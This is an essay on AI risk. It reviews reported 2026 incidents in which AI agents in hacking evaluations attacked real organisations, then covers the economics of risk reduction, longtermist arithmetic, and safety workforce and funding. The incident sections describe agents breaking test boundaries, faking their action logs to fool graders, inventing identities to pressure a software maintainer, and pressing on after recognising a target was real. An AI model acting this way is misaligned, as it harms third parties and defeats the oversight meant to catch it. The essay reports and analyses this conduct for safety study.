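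A few agents called the attack unethical and withdrew. Even the agent that had found the Hugging Face passwords vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access to a dataset, because it considered this social engineering, meaning manipulating people to get past security. But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part. In about 1,300 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did so.

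This counts somewhat against LeCun's hope that many good AI systems would protect people from a bad one. But he has in mind a variety of systems, and about 95% of the attackers were copies of a single model, so it isn't a fair test of his idea. It suggests more narrowly that copies of one model are bad at protecting people from each other.

The agents also tried to hide what they had done, mostly from the grader. At least 20% showed clear interest in altering the record of their own actions, and about 7% managed to fake small parts of it as an experiment. Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs of agents trying to hide from people. The clearest cases were at Hugging Face, where some agents gave malicious code a harmless-sounding description.

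Wijk and colleagues describe the investigation's serious weaknesses at length. They spent six days at OpenAI and had too much material to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse it. It made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, and they couldn't rule out that it lied to them. They had no access to the research model that did most of the hacking. Their agreement with OpenAI also did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, which is what someone worried about a catastrophe would most want to know.

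### Anthropic's three break-ins

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own hacking-test runs for anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs, about one in 23,500, in which a Claude model broke into a real organisation's systems. The break-ins affected three organisations, and the two that Anthropic reached had not noticed them. The earliest was in April.

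Anthropic told these agents that they were in a simulation with no internet access, and asked them to find a flag on a fictional company's network. The agents were in fact online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environment, so they hadn't broken out of anything. Each of the three models involved reacted differently to signs that its target was real.

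Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest, attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional one. Over four runs, it obtained passwords and got into a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. In all four, it recognised at some point that the company was real but continued the attack.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site for programmers, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used passwords stolen from the company to get further into its systems. Early in the run, it had reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then concluded that it was still in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.

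The newest of the three, an internal research model, scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped once it identified the company as real and unrelated to the test.

Anthropic is somewhat encouraged that the newest model behaved best. But it warns that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison, and Mythos 5 behaved much worse in another set of tests that July.

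### Britain's 122 test runs

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, had an incident of its own. It was comparing two simulated computer networks that it uses for hacking tests, and ran seven models on them, 122 times in all. It gave the agents open internet access on purpose, because a human attacker would have it, and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* records 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the runs. Its totals imply this split between the models:

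| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The 21% doesn't measure the chance that Mythos 5 misbehaves in such a test. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one long effort by a single agent, and the runs influenced each other because an agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. AISI says it can't tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

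In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, whose code anybody can use and propose changes to. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A maintainer rejected the code. AISI noticed unusual traffic leaving its systems on 28 July, three days after the first of these actions, and shut down every run within an hour of the alert.

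AISI found no resulting harm to anyone, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it. Flaws in the test partly explain the agents' behaviour. Nobody had told them what they mustn't do on the internet, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made the challenge look impossible to solve by permitted means. But agents also acted this way in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve it properly. AISI hasn't established how far the agents believed that the people they were deceiving were fictional.

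### Misaligned models or badly built tests?

Anthropic considers its own three cases "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that gives a model tools and instructions.) This is a reasonable description of most of what happened. The hacking tests instructed the models to attack something, Anthropic had given them false information about where they were, and it found no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. The description fits Opus 4.7 less well, since it continued after recognising that the target company was real.

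The OpenAI case is much harder to describe this way. ExploitGym's instructions allowed the agents to use only the intended weakness, and many of them wrote that what they were doing was out of bounds. They had also broken through the barriers themselves, whereas Anthropic's models used an opening that somebody had left. AISI's case falls somewhere in between, because the internet access was deliberate, but inventing people to deceive a volunteer programmer goes well beyond using it.

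Using means that nobody intended counts as misalignment, and much of the behaviour at all three organisations fits that description. The agents reached real victims because the tests were poorly contained. Better containment would have prevented the damage without changing what the agents were trying to do.

After the incident, OpenAI built a test that measures how often a model attacks the surrounding infrastructure while working on ExploitGym tasks. When it gave the model the harness and standing instructions that ChatGPT has in ordinary use, the rate fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. This supports the view that the test conditions were to blame, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face had neither. But OpenAI was testing its own models, and it published the ratio without the underlying rates. A hundredfold drop from a high rate can still leave many attacks when tens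 of thousands of agents are running. The result also shows that the model's behaviour depends heavily on instructions that someone else could leave out.

It is easier to answer the commentators, mentioned by the law firm Pinsent Masons, who wondered whether the incidents were a stunt to advertise powerful new tools. Hugging Face had gone to law enforcement before it knew whose agents were involved, and AISI has no model to sell. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies and wants independent researchers to investigate the worst, including how training produced the motives behind them.

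Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their runs, so that other agents could learn from the result. People who doubt that AI systems will seek power can cite this behaviour, but many of the volunteers weren't giving up much, because they believed the grader would fail them anyway or had little computing time left. One that was reluctant to lose its remaining time tried to delay its experiment. Instrumental convergence predicts that an agent will protect itself only while that helps its goal, so it also predicts that an agent will crash if crashing serves its goal better.

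The harm was also modest. A few companies lost passwords and private data, far less than the trillion dollars of damage in Carlsmith's fourth premise or the permanent loss of human power in his fifth. The incidents mainly bear on his third premise, about how hard alignment is. Anyone who expected ordinary training to produce models that stop at a clear boundary should find that premise somewhat more likely. Carlsmith also expected testing to expose many bad systems before release. In a sense it did, since the model mainly responsible at OpenAI was a research model that never reached the public, but he was thinking of tests that are themselves harmless.

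These cases can't settle how a superintelligence would behave. The agents wrote their plans down where people could read them, got in each other's way, and spent days attacking a company because they had misunderstood how a test was marked. A far more capable system would make fewer such mistakes. It might understand its developers' wishes better and care about them, as Thorstad would expect, or it might understand them equally well and learn not to write its plans down. The events of July are consistent with both possibilities.

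### How the companies responded

OpenAI locked away the research model and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when it published its findings on 26 August. It moved staff to security and alignment, and admitted to significant costs and delays. It now requires automatic monitoring of its stronger models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in reinforcement learning or in tests. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that an alert of the most serious kind is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

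OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. Before the incident, it already used similar monitoring on much of its other work, but not on these tests. It has also expanded training that rewards models for stopping when a task is broken or impossible.

Anthropic halted all its hacking tests on 23 July, the day it began its search. Anthropic and AISI are both arranging for METR to review what happened. AISI will now require a reason for giving agents internet access in a test, and is building monitoring that can block an action during a test.

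These steps are some evidence that people learn from smaller accidents before a large one happens. But OpenAI took the expensive ones only after the attack on another company, although its own staff had seen the first signs in May and June. OpenAI expects other developers' models, including ones that anybody can download, to reach similar abilities soon, and those developers have no obligation to pause.

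## How much would reducing the risk be worth, and does the answer depend on the far future?

Pausing a training run or moving staff to safety work costs money, and a larger effort against misaligned AI would cost far more. Governments already have a method for deciding how much to spend on reducing risks of death, such as those from road accidents and pollution. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, has applied it to AI and gets very large sums counting only people alive today. Longtermists, who think that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time, get much larger sums by counting everyone who might ever live.

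### The price of a 1% risk

Suppose 10,000 people each face a 1 in 10,000 risk of dying this year, and each would pay $1,000 to get rid of it. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent, on average, one death. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life. They estimate it by asking people what they would pay, or by looking at what people spend on smoke alarms and how much extra they earn in dangerous jobs. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley give the US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 as $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

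Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, values a life at $10 million. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth $100,000 per person, more than the roughly $85,000 of GDP that the US produces per person in a year. If the danger comes at some point in the next twenty years, people could spread the payment over that time, at $5,000 a year each. Jones gives this as about 5% of GDP, though with his figures it is closer to 6%.

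Jones compares this with Covid. The United States lost nearly 4% of GDP when people limited their economic activity to avoid a disease with a mortality rate of around 0.3%, and he thinks the risk from AI is at least that large. He admits the comparison is loose, since the pandemic was fairly short and nobody knows whether 4% was the right amount to give up.

The $100,000 is what people would pay to eliminate the risk entirely, which nobody is offering to do. The figure is also extrapolated from much smaller risks, and someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk may not have $100,000 to spend on avoiding a 1 in 100 risk. Jones built a model to address both problems.

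### Jones's model

In the model, a typical person has an income *y* and divides it between consumption *c* and spending *x* on making AI safer. Extinction can happen only once, at the end of a period that lasts *T* years. The person chooses *x* to make the following as large as possible:

> u(*c*) + (1 − δ(*x*)) × β × V, where *c* + *x* = *y*

Here u(*c*) is the satisfaction from consuming *c*, δ(*x*) is the risk of extinction after spending *x*, V is the value of the rest of the person's life, and β discounts it because it comes later. The person should keep spending until the last dollar would bring as much satisfaction through consumption as it brings through a better chance of survival. Rearranging that condition gives

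> *s* / (1 − *s*) = η × δ × (value of remaining life ÷ yearly consumption)

where *s* is the share of income to spend on safety, and η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Average consumption is about $56,000 a year, so a $10 million life is worth roughly 180 years of it. Jones puts in what he considers low values for the other two terms, 0.01 for η and 1% for δ, and the right-hand side comes to 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%.

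To get more exact answers, he has to specify how the risk responds to money:

> δ(*x*) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−α*x*)

δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, and φ is the share of it that money could ever remove. The speed α depends on ξ, the fraction of this removable risk that would go if the country spent an entire year's GDP on the problem. In the baseline case, δ₀ is 1%, φ and ξ are both one half, and the period is ten years. A year of US GDP, about $31 trillion, then lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%, and a second year's worth lowers it to 0.625%.

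These are Jones's results for the baseline and for changes to one assumption at a time:

| Case | Best spending, % of GDP per year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 | 0.67% |
| Initial risk 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39% |
| Initial risk 2% | 23.2 | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9 | 0.93% |
| Money can remove 80% of the risk | 20.8 | 0.39% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 | 0.93% |
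| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 | 0.57% |
| Life worth $5 million | 8.3 | 0.78% |
| Life worth $15 million | 20.2 | 0.62% |
| Danger arrives after 5 years | 16.9 | 0.78% |
| Danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2 | 0.62% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5 | 0.56% |

As spending becomes more effective, the best share to spend first rises and then falls. It rises from 7.2% to 15.8% as effectiveness (ξ) goes from 20% to 50%, because the money does more good, but falls to 12.5% when ξ reaches 80%, because a smaller sum then eliminates most of the removable risk. A longer period lowers the yearly share because people can spread the spending over more years.

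Nobody knows the right values for the model's inputs, so Jones also ran it ten million times with values drawn at random. For example, the initial risk varied from 0% to 2%, and the share of that risk that spending could remove varied from 0% to 100%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, which Gilson (2026), an interview with Jones, reports as slightly more than 8%. It was at least 1% of GDP in about 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. When Jones let the initial risk go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7% of GDP.

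Spending nothing is best when the risk is small or money does little to reduce it. Jones gives an approximate test for this:

> ξ × *T* × *W* < 1

*W* is the value of eliminating all the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. A forty-year-old will have fewer years left when the danger arrives, so Jones lowers the value of a life to about 120 years of consumption. Multiplying this by the 1% risk and by the half of that risk that money can remove gives a *W* of 0.6. The baseline result is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, well above 1. If money were a fifth as effective, or could remove only a fifth as much of the risk, the result would be 0.6 and the best amount to spend would be zero.

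### A problem with the ten years

This test appears to contain a mistake that affects all of the model's results. In the baseline, eliminating all the removable risk is worth 0.6 years of GDP. Spending one year's GDP eliminates half of that risk, so the benefit is worth only 0.3 years of GDP. In dollars, each person gives up $85,000 to cut the risk by 0.25 percentage points, which is worth $25,000 at $10 million per life. The cost exceeds the benefit, yet the best policy in the model is to spend even more, over 1.5 years of GDP in total.

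The problem comes from the *T* in the test. Spending for ten years removes more risk than spending for one, but it also costs ten times as much. Jones treats the income of the whole ten-year period as one unit but measures the value of a life in single years of consumption. He never converts one into the other, although he did divide by the number of years in the simple version.

With the units matched, the best spending in the baseline is zero, and the risk within the decade would have to exceed about 2.4% before the first dollar paid for itself. The model multiplies the risk by the value of a life, so dividing the value of a life by ten can be offset by multiplying the risk by ten. The 15.8% in the first row of the table is therefore the right answer for a risk of 10%, and the 8.3% in the second row is right for a risk of 5%. The average of 8.1% would also fall, but calculating how far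 would require rerunning the simulations.

The median AI researcher put the risk at 5% in AI Impacts' 2023 survey and 10% in the newer one. Someone who expects a risk of that size within ten years can justify spending enormous sums to reduce it, even on Jones's assumptions. The survey question, however, had no ten-year limit and included permanent disempowerment as well as extinction. Someone who puts the risk at 1% needs better evidence that the spending would work.

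### How effective the money has to be

Jones's baseline assumes that early spending achieves rather little. The shape of his risk curve makes the first billion dollars hardly more useful than the hundredth, whereas in a young field the early money may pay for the best ideas. It therefore helps to use the value of a life to calculate how much a project would have to reduce the risk to justify its cost. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion. An extra $1 billion is worth spending if it lowers the chance of everyone dying by at least about 3 in 10 million. In Jones's baseline, $1 billion lowers it by about 1 in 10 million.

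Nobody has measured how effective spending is at reducing the risk, so Jones lets its effectiveness range from almost nothing to almost perfect. A high willingness to pay also doesn't create useful projects. In 1900, many families would have given everything they owned to cure a child's tuberculosis, but nobody discovered a drug that could do it until the 1940s.

In slides from August 2025, Jones concludes more modestly that spending a third of 1% of GDP, or about $100 billion a year, is easy to justify. Ten years of this spending would cost $1 trillion, and would be worth it if it reduced the risk from 1% to 0.97%. That reduction seems reasonable to hope for, but somebody would still have to find $100 billion of useful work every year, far more than anyone now spends.

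### Who would pay

In *Existential AI risk*, a published discussion of Jones's paper, the economist Judith Chevalier (2025) says that his core conclusion "seems incontrovertible" and doesn't raise the problem with the units. But she questions whether any government would act on that conclusion. A country that pays for a vaccine can give it to its own citizens first, whereas stopping an AI system from killing everyone protects the whole world, and Americans are only about 4% of the world's population. Other governments can leave the United States to pay. If the United States slows down its AI development, poorer countries that badly want the economic benefits may even speed up theirs.

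Asteroids raise the same difficulty, because a nation that deflects one also protects people who paid nothing. Chevalier puts the chance of an asteroid destroying all or a large part of the United States at about 2.4 in a million per year. She guesses that American efforts since 2015, including a 2022 test that changed an asteroid's path, have halved that risk at a cost of up to $3 billion. Over ten years, the expected saving is about 4,000 American lives, at roughly $0.75 million each. The comparable figure in Jones's paper is $7.5 million. If the government spends only a tenth of what its own rules imply on a well-understood danger, it may not spend much on AI risk, which experts still argue about.

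The $0.75 million is an unreliable measure of what Americans would be willing to pay. Chevalier assumes constant returns, so that each further dollar would have reduced the danger as much as the earlier ones. If the early money achieved most of the reduction, the government may have spent little because the job was cheap. But Congress ordered NASA in 2005 to find the larger nearby asteroids and at first gave it hardly any money for the search, although asteroid defence is popular. In a 2023 poll, only 9% of American adults thought NASA shouldn't do it at all.

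Shulman and Thornley are more hopeful about sharing the cost. They imagine a programme that costs $1 trillion and lowers the risk of a global catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point. By their cautious estimate, the benefit to Americans is too small to justify the United States paying for it alone, but if a group of countries shared the cost, each would gain more than it paid.

### Gans's reply to Jones

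The economist Joshua Gans, who attended the conference where Jones's paper set off much of the discussion, thinks the argument for spending skips a step. In his view, the only known way to reduce the danger from superintelligence is to slow AI down dramatically, and people won't do this because AI is too valuable. But the usual reason to expect a superintelligence to kill people is that it would fear being switched off. Gans argues that if people value AI too much even to slow it down, they have no reason to threaten to switch it off, and it has no reason to kill them. The danger would begin only once AI stopped being useful. Gans worries more about people using AI to do harm before then.

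*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) makes the related criticism that models like Jones's assume the harm and leave out what a misaligned superintelligence would gain by helping or harming humans.

Gans identifies a real gap in the argument, but he fills it with only one motive, self-preservation. A system that expects no threat from people might still take their resources because those resources are useful for its goal. And people can value AI in general while threatening a particular system, as companies do whenever they replace a model with a better one. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how a test was graded, which self-preservation doesn't explain. Companies can also try to reduce the risk without slowing AI down, by monitoring their models more closely and paying for research, although nobody knows how well this would work on a superintelligence.

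### Counting everyone who might ever live

Extinction would also prevent future generations from being born. In 2013 Nick Bostrom gave an example he considered conservative, in which one billion people live on Earth at any time for the next billion years, each for a hundred years. That makes 10¹⁶ future lives, so lowering the chance of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth 100 million lives in expectation. Counting only the eight billion people alive today, the same reduction would be worth 80 lives.

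The estimated number of future lives grows if people leave Earth. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill consider 10²⁷ future lives in the solar system and 10³⁶ in the Milky Way. They also estimate that early efforts to detect dangerous asteroids cost fourteen cents per expected life saved.

If these calculations are right, almost no sacrifice by people now alive is too great. Shulman and Thornley regard this as a serious defect in an argument meant to persuade a democratic government. Voters would soon remove a government that followed the argument through. Such a government might pay researchers large salaries to stay away from risky technologies, build underground colonies whose residents never leave, and cut pensions and medical care to pay for it all.

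### Thorstad's corrections

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, accepts for the sake of argument that a future with more happy people is better, but he thinks longtermists have made mistakes in the arithmetic.

Bostrom's millionth of a percentage point refers to the chance of extinction at any time in the next billion years, so it is less tiny than it sounds. For humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long, the risk of extinction would have to stay below two in a million in every century, for ten million centuries. Many longtermists put the risk at 15% to 20% in this century alone. People today may be able to lower the risk in this century or the next, but they have very little influence over the risk a million centuries from now.

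A danger that returns every century also shortens the future that any one rescue can save. If the risk is the same *r* in each century, humanity can expect to survive (1 − *r*)/*r* more centuries, which is four centuries at a risk of 20% and 99 at a risk of 1%. Lowering the risk by an amount *f* in this century only is then worth

> lives per century × *f* / *r*

With Bostrom's assumed population of one billion, his estimate of 100 million lives falls to 50 if the risk is 20% per century, and to 1,000 if it is 1%. The first figure is lower than the 80 lives counted among people now alive because his assumed population is much smaller than today's.

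The formula has the odd consequence that the more dangerous someone thinks the coming centuries are, the less they should care about preserving the far future, because something else will probably destroy it anyway. Longtermists can avoid this by arguing that the danger is high now but will soon fall to almost nothing and stay there, a claim known as the time of perils hypothesis. Thorstad thinks much of their case depends on this hypothesis, and he doubts it is true.

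He applied the same corrections to a well-known proposal to spend $250 billion on preventing biological catastrophes. One version of the original calculation gave a cost of $18 to $50 per year of life saved. If the total risk is 20% per century and we count only the benefit of lowering the risk in this century, the cost rises to $35,000 to $100,000. Good health charities save a year of life for about $100.

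Thorstad's remaining correction is to the assumption behind the longtermist totals that people will fill whatever space they have. Birth rates have fallen below replacement in most rich countries and are falling elsewhere. The economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears calculated that if the world settles at 1.66 births per woman, only twenty to thirty billion more people will ever be born. Counting future people would then make extinction about four times as bad as counting only the eight billion alive today, far below Bostrom's factor of about a million. But projecting one birth rate over many centuries is very uncertain, and Thorstad leaves out digital minds, which people could perhaps copy in huge numbers.

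*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* argues that none of this lowers the numbers far enough. Suppose there is a 10% chance that humanity can reach a state in which extinction is practically impossible, perhaps with the help of advanced AI. Suppose also that after surviving one danger, humanity has a 10% chance of reaching that state before something else destroys it. Together, these assumptions reduce the value of protecting the far future by a factor of 100. In Bostrom's example, 100 million lives become one million, which is still far more than 80.

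This reply keeps the stakes very high, but only by adding assumptions. Almost all the value now comes from the possibility of near-permanent safety, and no evidence supports the 10% figures. One reader pointed out in a comment on the article that the case now depends on a dangerous technology that can eliminate every other danger if people use it well. Someone who doesn't believe superintelligence is possible has little reason to accept that.

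### Tiny probabilities and unforeseeable effects

*Contra Thorstad* then uses much larger numbers, giving a 0.01% chance to a future with 10⁵² happy people and concluding that reducing the risk by one in 10²⁰ would add 10²⁸ lives in expectation. By this reasoning, a donor should turn down a vaccine certain to save a million children in favour of a scheme that will almost certainly achieve nothing. Philosophers call this fanaticism, and many of them take it as a sign that multiplying value by probability stops being a good guide when the probabilities are this small. *Contra Thorstad* accepts fanaticism, and adds that any chance at all of infinitely many happy minds makes the expected value infinite. Another reader objected that every alternative would then have infinite expected value too, because the same tiny chance of an infinite future remains whatever anyone does, so the calculation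 can't help anyone choose.

People who worry about AI can reply that a 5% or 10% chance of catastrophe isn't tiny. A single donor may have only a tiny effect on that chance, but a single voter has only a tiny effect on an election, and voting can still be worthwhile. This is a good answer about the danger itself, but not about the size of the future, because the largest numbers there still come from outcomes that almost certainly won't happen.

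Another objection is that nobody can foresee the effects of their actions over such long periods. A driver's choice of road might delay the future founder of a world government or that founder's chief opponent, and the driver can't tell which would be better. Longtermists hoped that work on existential risk would avoid this problem, because researchers can identify some of the dangers now and preventing extinction seems good whatever follows. Thorstad replies that if the leading calculations left out three important factors, they have probably left out others. For alignment research, one obvious possibility is that a method that makes AI models more reliable also makes them easier to sell, which may bring more powerful models sooner. This is a reason to distrust any calculation that treats the research's effects on the distant future as known to be good, though it doesn't prove that the research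 is harmful.

### If AI systems carry on without us

Although an AI takeover would be terrible for the people it killed, some effective altruists question whether it would destroy the value of the far future. An asteroid that killed everyone might leave no civilisation behind, but a misaligned superintelligence could build its own. If AI systems can be conscious and live good lives, someone who cares equally about all such lives has no obvious reason to prefer that humans live them.

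The usual replies are that AI systems may not be conscious, or may fill the universe with things that have no value. People who make the argument answer that the evidence is equally thin on both sides, and that an AI civilisation could turn out better than a human one. Other people care about humanity and what it has built, and don't think they need an impartial justification for that.

A small chance that AI successors would live well makes little difference to the longtermist case for preventing a takeover. If there is a 30% chance that their future would be as good as a human one, and it would otherwise be worthless, 70% of the expected loss remains. The argument has much more force for someone who expects an AI civilisation to be, on average, about as good as a human one. For that person, the far future gives little or no reason to prevent a takeover, and the remaining reason is what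 it would do to people alive at the time.

### If only people now alive count

Shulman and Thornley designed their own case for spending to work in this situation. They consider a ten-year programme against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, which they expect to cost the United States less than $400 billion. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people, and assume the programme lowers the chance of one by at least 0.1 percentage points.

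With a world population of under nine billion, an American would have at least a 5/9 chance of dying in such a catastrophe. The programme therefore saves about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million each, the low end of the official range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then assume that the government pays the full cost at the start and gets the benefit only after ten years. They discount the benefit by 7% a year, which leaves $646 billion. About 80% of the years of life saved belong to Americans alive today, so their share is worth $517 billion, still more than the cost.

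The 0.1-point figure is a judgement. Shulman and Thornley find it plausible that, across a thousand worlds like this one, the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one. Their best guess is 0.5 points. But most of the money would go to protection against pandemics. AI safety and governance would get at most $10 billion, about 3% of the total, so the programme could easily pass the test even if its AI part were useless.

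By the same cautious method, $10 billion of AI work would be worth the money if it lowered the risk by about 1 in 50,000, counting only people alive today. In Jones's baseline, that sum lowers the risk by only about 1 in 900,000. Someone who thinks a few billion dollars could noticeably improve the odds therefore has a good case for spending them, even without counting future generations, but someone who accepts Jones's baseline does not unless they think the danger is several times larger than 1%.

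Slowing AI down is harder to justify on behalf of people now alive, because they would also lose the benefits of AI. In an earlier paper, summarised in his slides, Jones asked how large a one-time risk of extinction people should accept in return for AI that makes the economy grow by 10% a year. The answer is as much as 33% if they still value extra wealth highly once they are rich, but 2% or lower if they care less and less about it as they get richer. If AI would also halve death rates by curing diseases such as cancer, even these more cautious people should accept a risk of about 25%, because many of them would otherwise die of something AI could have cured. Jones warns that such results are neither predictions nor recommendations (Stanford GSB, 2024).

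A longtermist can call for delaying advanced AI by decades, because the delay would take away very little of a future that could last billions of years. For a seventy-year-old who counts only people now alive, the same delay may mean dying of a disease that AI could have cured. This person still has reason to fund alignment research, provided that it works and doesn't delay the cures for long.

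## Is alignment still short of money and people?

The value of another dollar or researcher depends partly on how much money and how many people the field already has. The largest charitable funder of AI safety expects to commit about six times as much in 2026 as it did in 2024. The number of people in the field has grown far more slowly, and many organisations now find it harder to recruit experienced researchers than to fund their salaries.

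### Counting the people

According to the most detailed public count, from September 2025, about 600 people work full-time in technical AI safety and about 500 in non-technical work such as policy research and campaigning, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. The totals are sums of estimates for 68 technical and 45 non-technical organisations, based largely on their websites. AI safety is broader than alignment, since it also includes work on misuse and security. Only 13 of the technical workers are at organisations listed under the foundational categories of theory, provably safe AI or agent foundations, which is the mathematical study of agents and their goals.

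The count omits university researchers who work on safety without belonging to a safety organisation, and many Chinese groups. It also includes some people who probably shouldn't be counted. For example, it lists 25 workers at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, but one of the centre's researchers thinks only about a quarter of its work is relevant to the risks of very advanced AI.

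Conference papers suggest that the estimate of 1,100 leaves out many university researchers. About 8.3% of the papers accepted in 2026 at ICLR and ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences, were about AI safety, compared with 0.3% at the three leading conferences in 2019. Of the 954 safety papers from 2026 whose full text was available, only 150 had a known link to a safety organisation or funder. These figures come from a language model that sorted papers by title and abstract, and it could count a paper on getting chatbots to swear as safety research even if the researchers never consider an AI takeover. Even so, 1,100 looks like a low estimate of the number of people whose work might help.

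In April 2026, people in the field were still asking for a reliable count of its workforce for that year. If the technical workforce kept growing at its average rate of 21% a year, it reached roughly 750 people by September.

### What the companies do themselves

The leading AI companies don't publish how many people they employ on safety. A columnist who couldn't get figures from them asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to estimate the number from LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. Glass.ai found 373 full-time safety workers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, according to Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* That was about 3.4% of the four companies' more than 11,000 employees.

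Glass.ai used a broad definition that covered security, chatbots' effects on users' mental health, and temporary fellows. Even so, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the numbers too low, though none offered better ones. Anthropic objected that safety work is spread across its main teams and that many more than the 119 people Glass.ai found there spend their days reducing risks. The count from September 2025 found only 40 technical safety workers at Anthropic. Estimates for a single company can therefore differ by a factor of three, depending on the definition of a safety worker.

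Publications aren't a much better guide. *How much of AI labs' research is safety*, an analysis from January 2026, used a language model to classify research from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic by title. It warns against comparing DeepMind directly with the other two, because DeepMind lists its papers in an index while OpenAI and Anthropic choose which posts to put on their websites.

Without a reliable headcount, outsiders can't tell how much the companies spend on alignment. If each of Glass.ai's 373 people cost $1 million a year in pay and computing (an invented figure), the total would be about $370 million. That would change any estimate of how neglected the problem is, but most comparisons leave out company spending.

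### Why the ratio to AI development proves little

The field's largest charitable funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy when Carlsmith wrote his report there. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and efforts to bring people into the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that it is on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million in August.

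AI development gets far more money. Cari Tuna, who founded Coefficient Giving with her husband, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, says in Forbes India's *Change agents* that hundreds of billions of dollars are going into making AI more capable. That is hundreds of dollars for each dollar Coefficient Giving commits.

The ratio of AI development spending to alignment spending is poor evidence that alignment needs more money, though people often cite it as proof. Much of the development money pays for chips and data centres, so if chips doubled in price, the ratio would rise without any change in how much alignment research the world needs. Similarly, checking a bridge's plans costs far less than the steel, but that doesn't mean the bridge needs more engineers. Some work, such as training a chatbot to follow instructions, could also count as either development or alignment.

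Ratios of people have the same weakness, because they depend on the comparison group. A count of 1,100 safety workers equals a tenth of the 11,000 employees of four companies. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, counted about 1.6 million American job postings for AI development since 2010, and 1,100 is about 0.07% of that.

The ratio is still relevant, because if more money for development brings stronger models sooner, safety researchers have less time to study each one. But the number of good projects that can't get funding is a better guide to whether another dollar would help.

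### What 800 applications reveal

Britain's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 as an international fund for alignment research, with over £15 million from governments, companies and charities. New backers, including OpenAI and Microsoft, later raised the total to £27 million.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the institute received more than 800 grant applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals, and 60 received grants. Some of the money went to people outside the usual safety organisations. Two economists, Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein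 and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict.

The 700 or so applications that missed the shortlist aren't good evidence of unmet demand, because many may have been irrelevant or impractical. The 41 that were shortlisted but not funded are better evidence. OpenAI says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its donation of $7.5 million (about £5.6 million) increased the number of vetted, high-quality projects the fund could support in that round. Money was therefore still a limit at the time of the donation.

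Removing that limit would not have cost much. If the whole £27 million went to the 60 winners, the average grant was £450,000. Funding the other 41 at the same level would have cost about £18 million ($25 million). Coefficient Giving committed fourteen times that amount in August 2026. Either some of the 41 weren't good enough, or willing funders and the people behind good projects were failing to find each other.

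### The new AI fortunes

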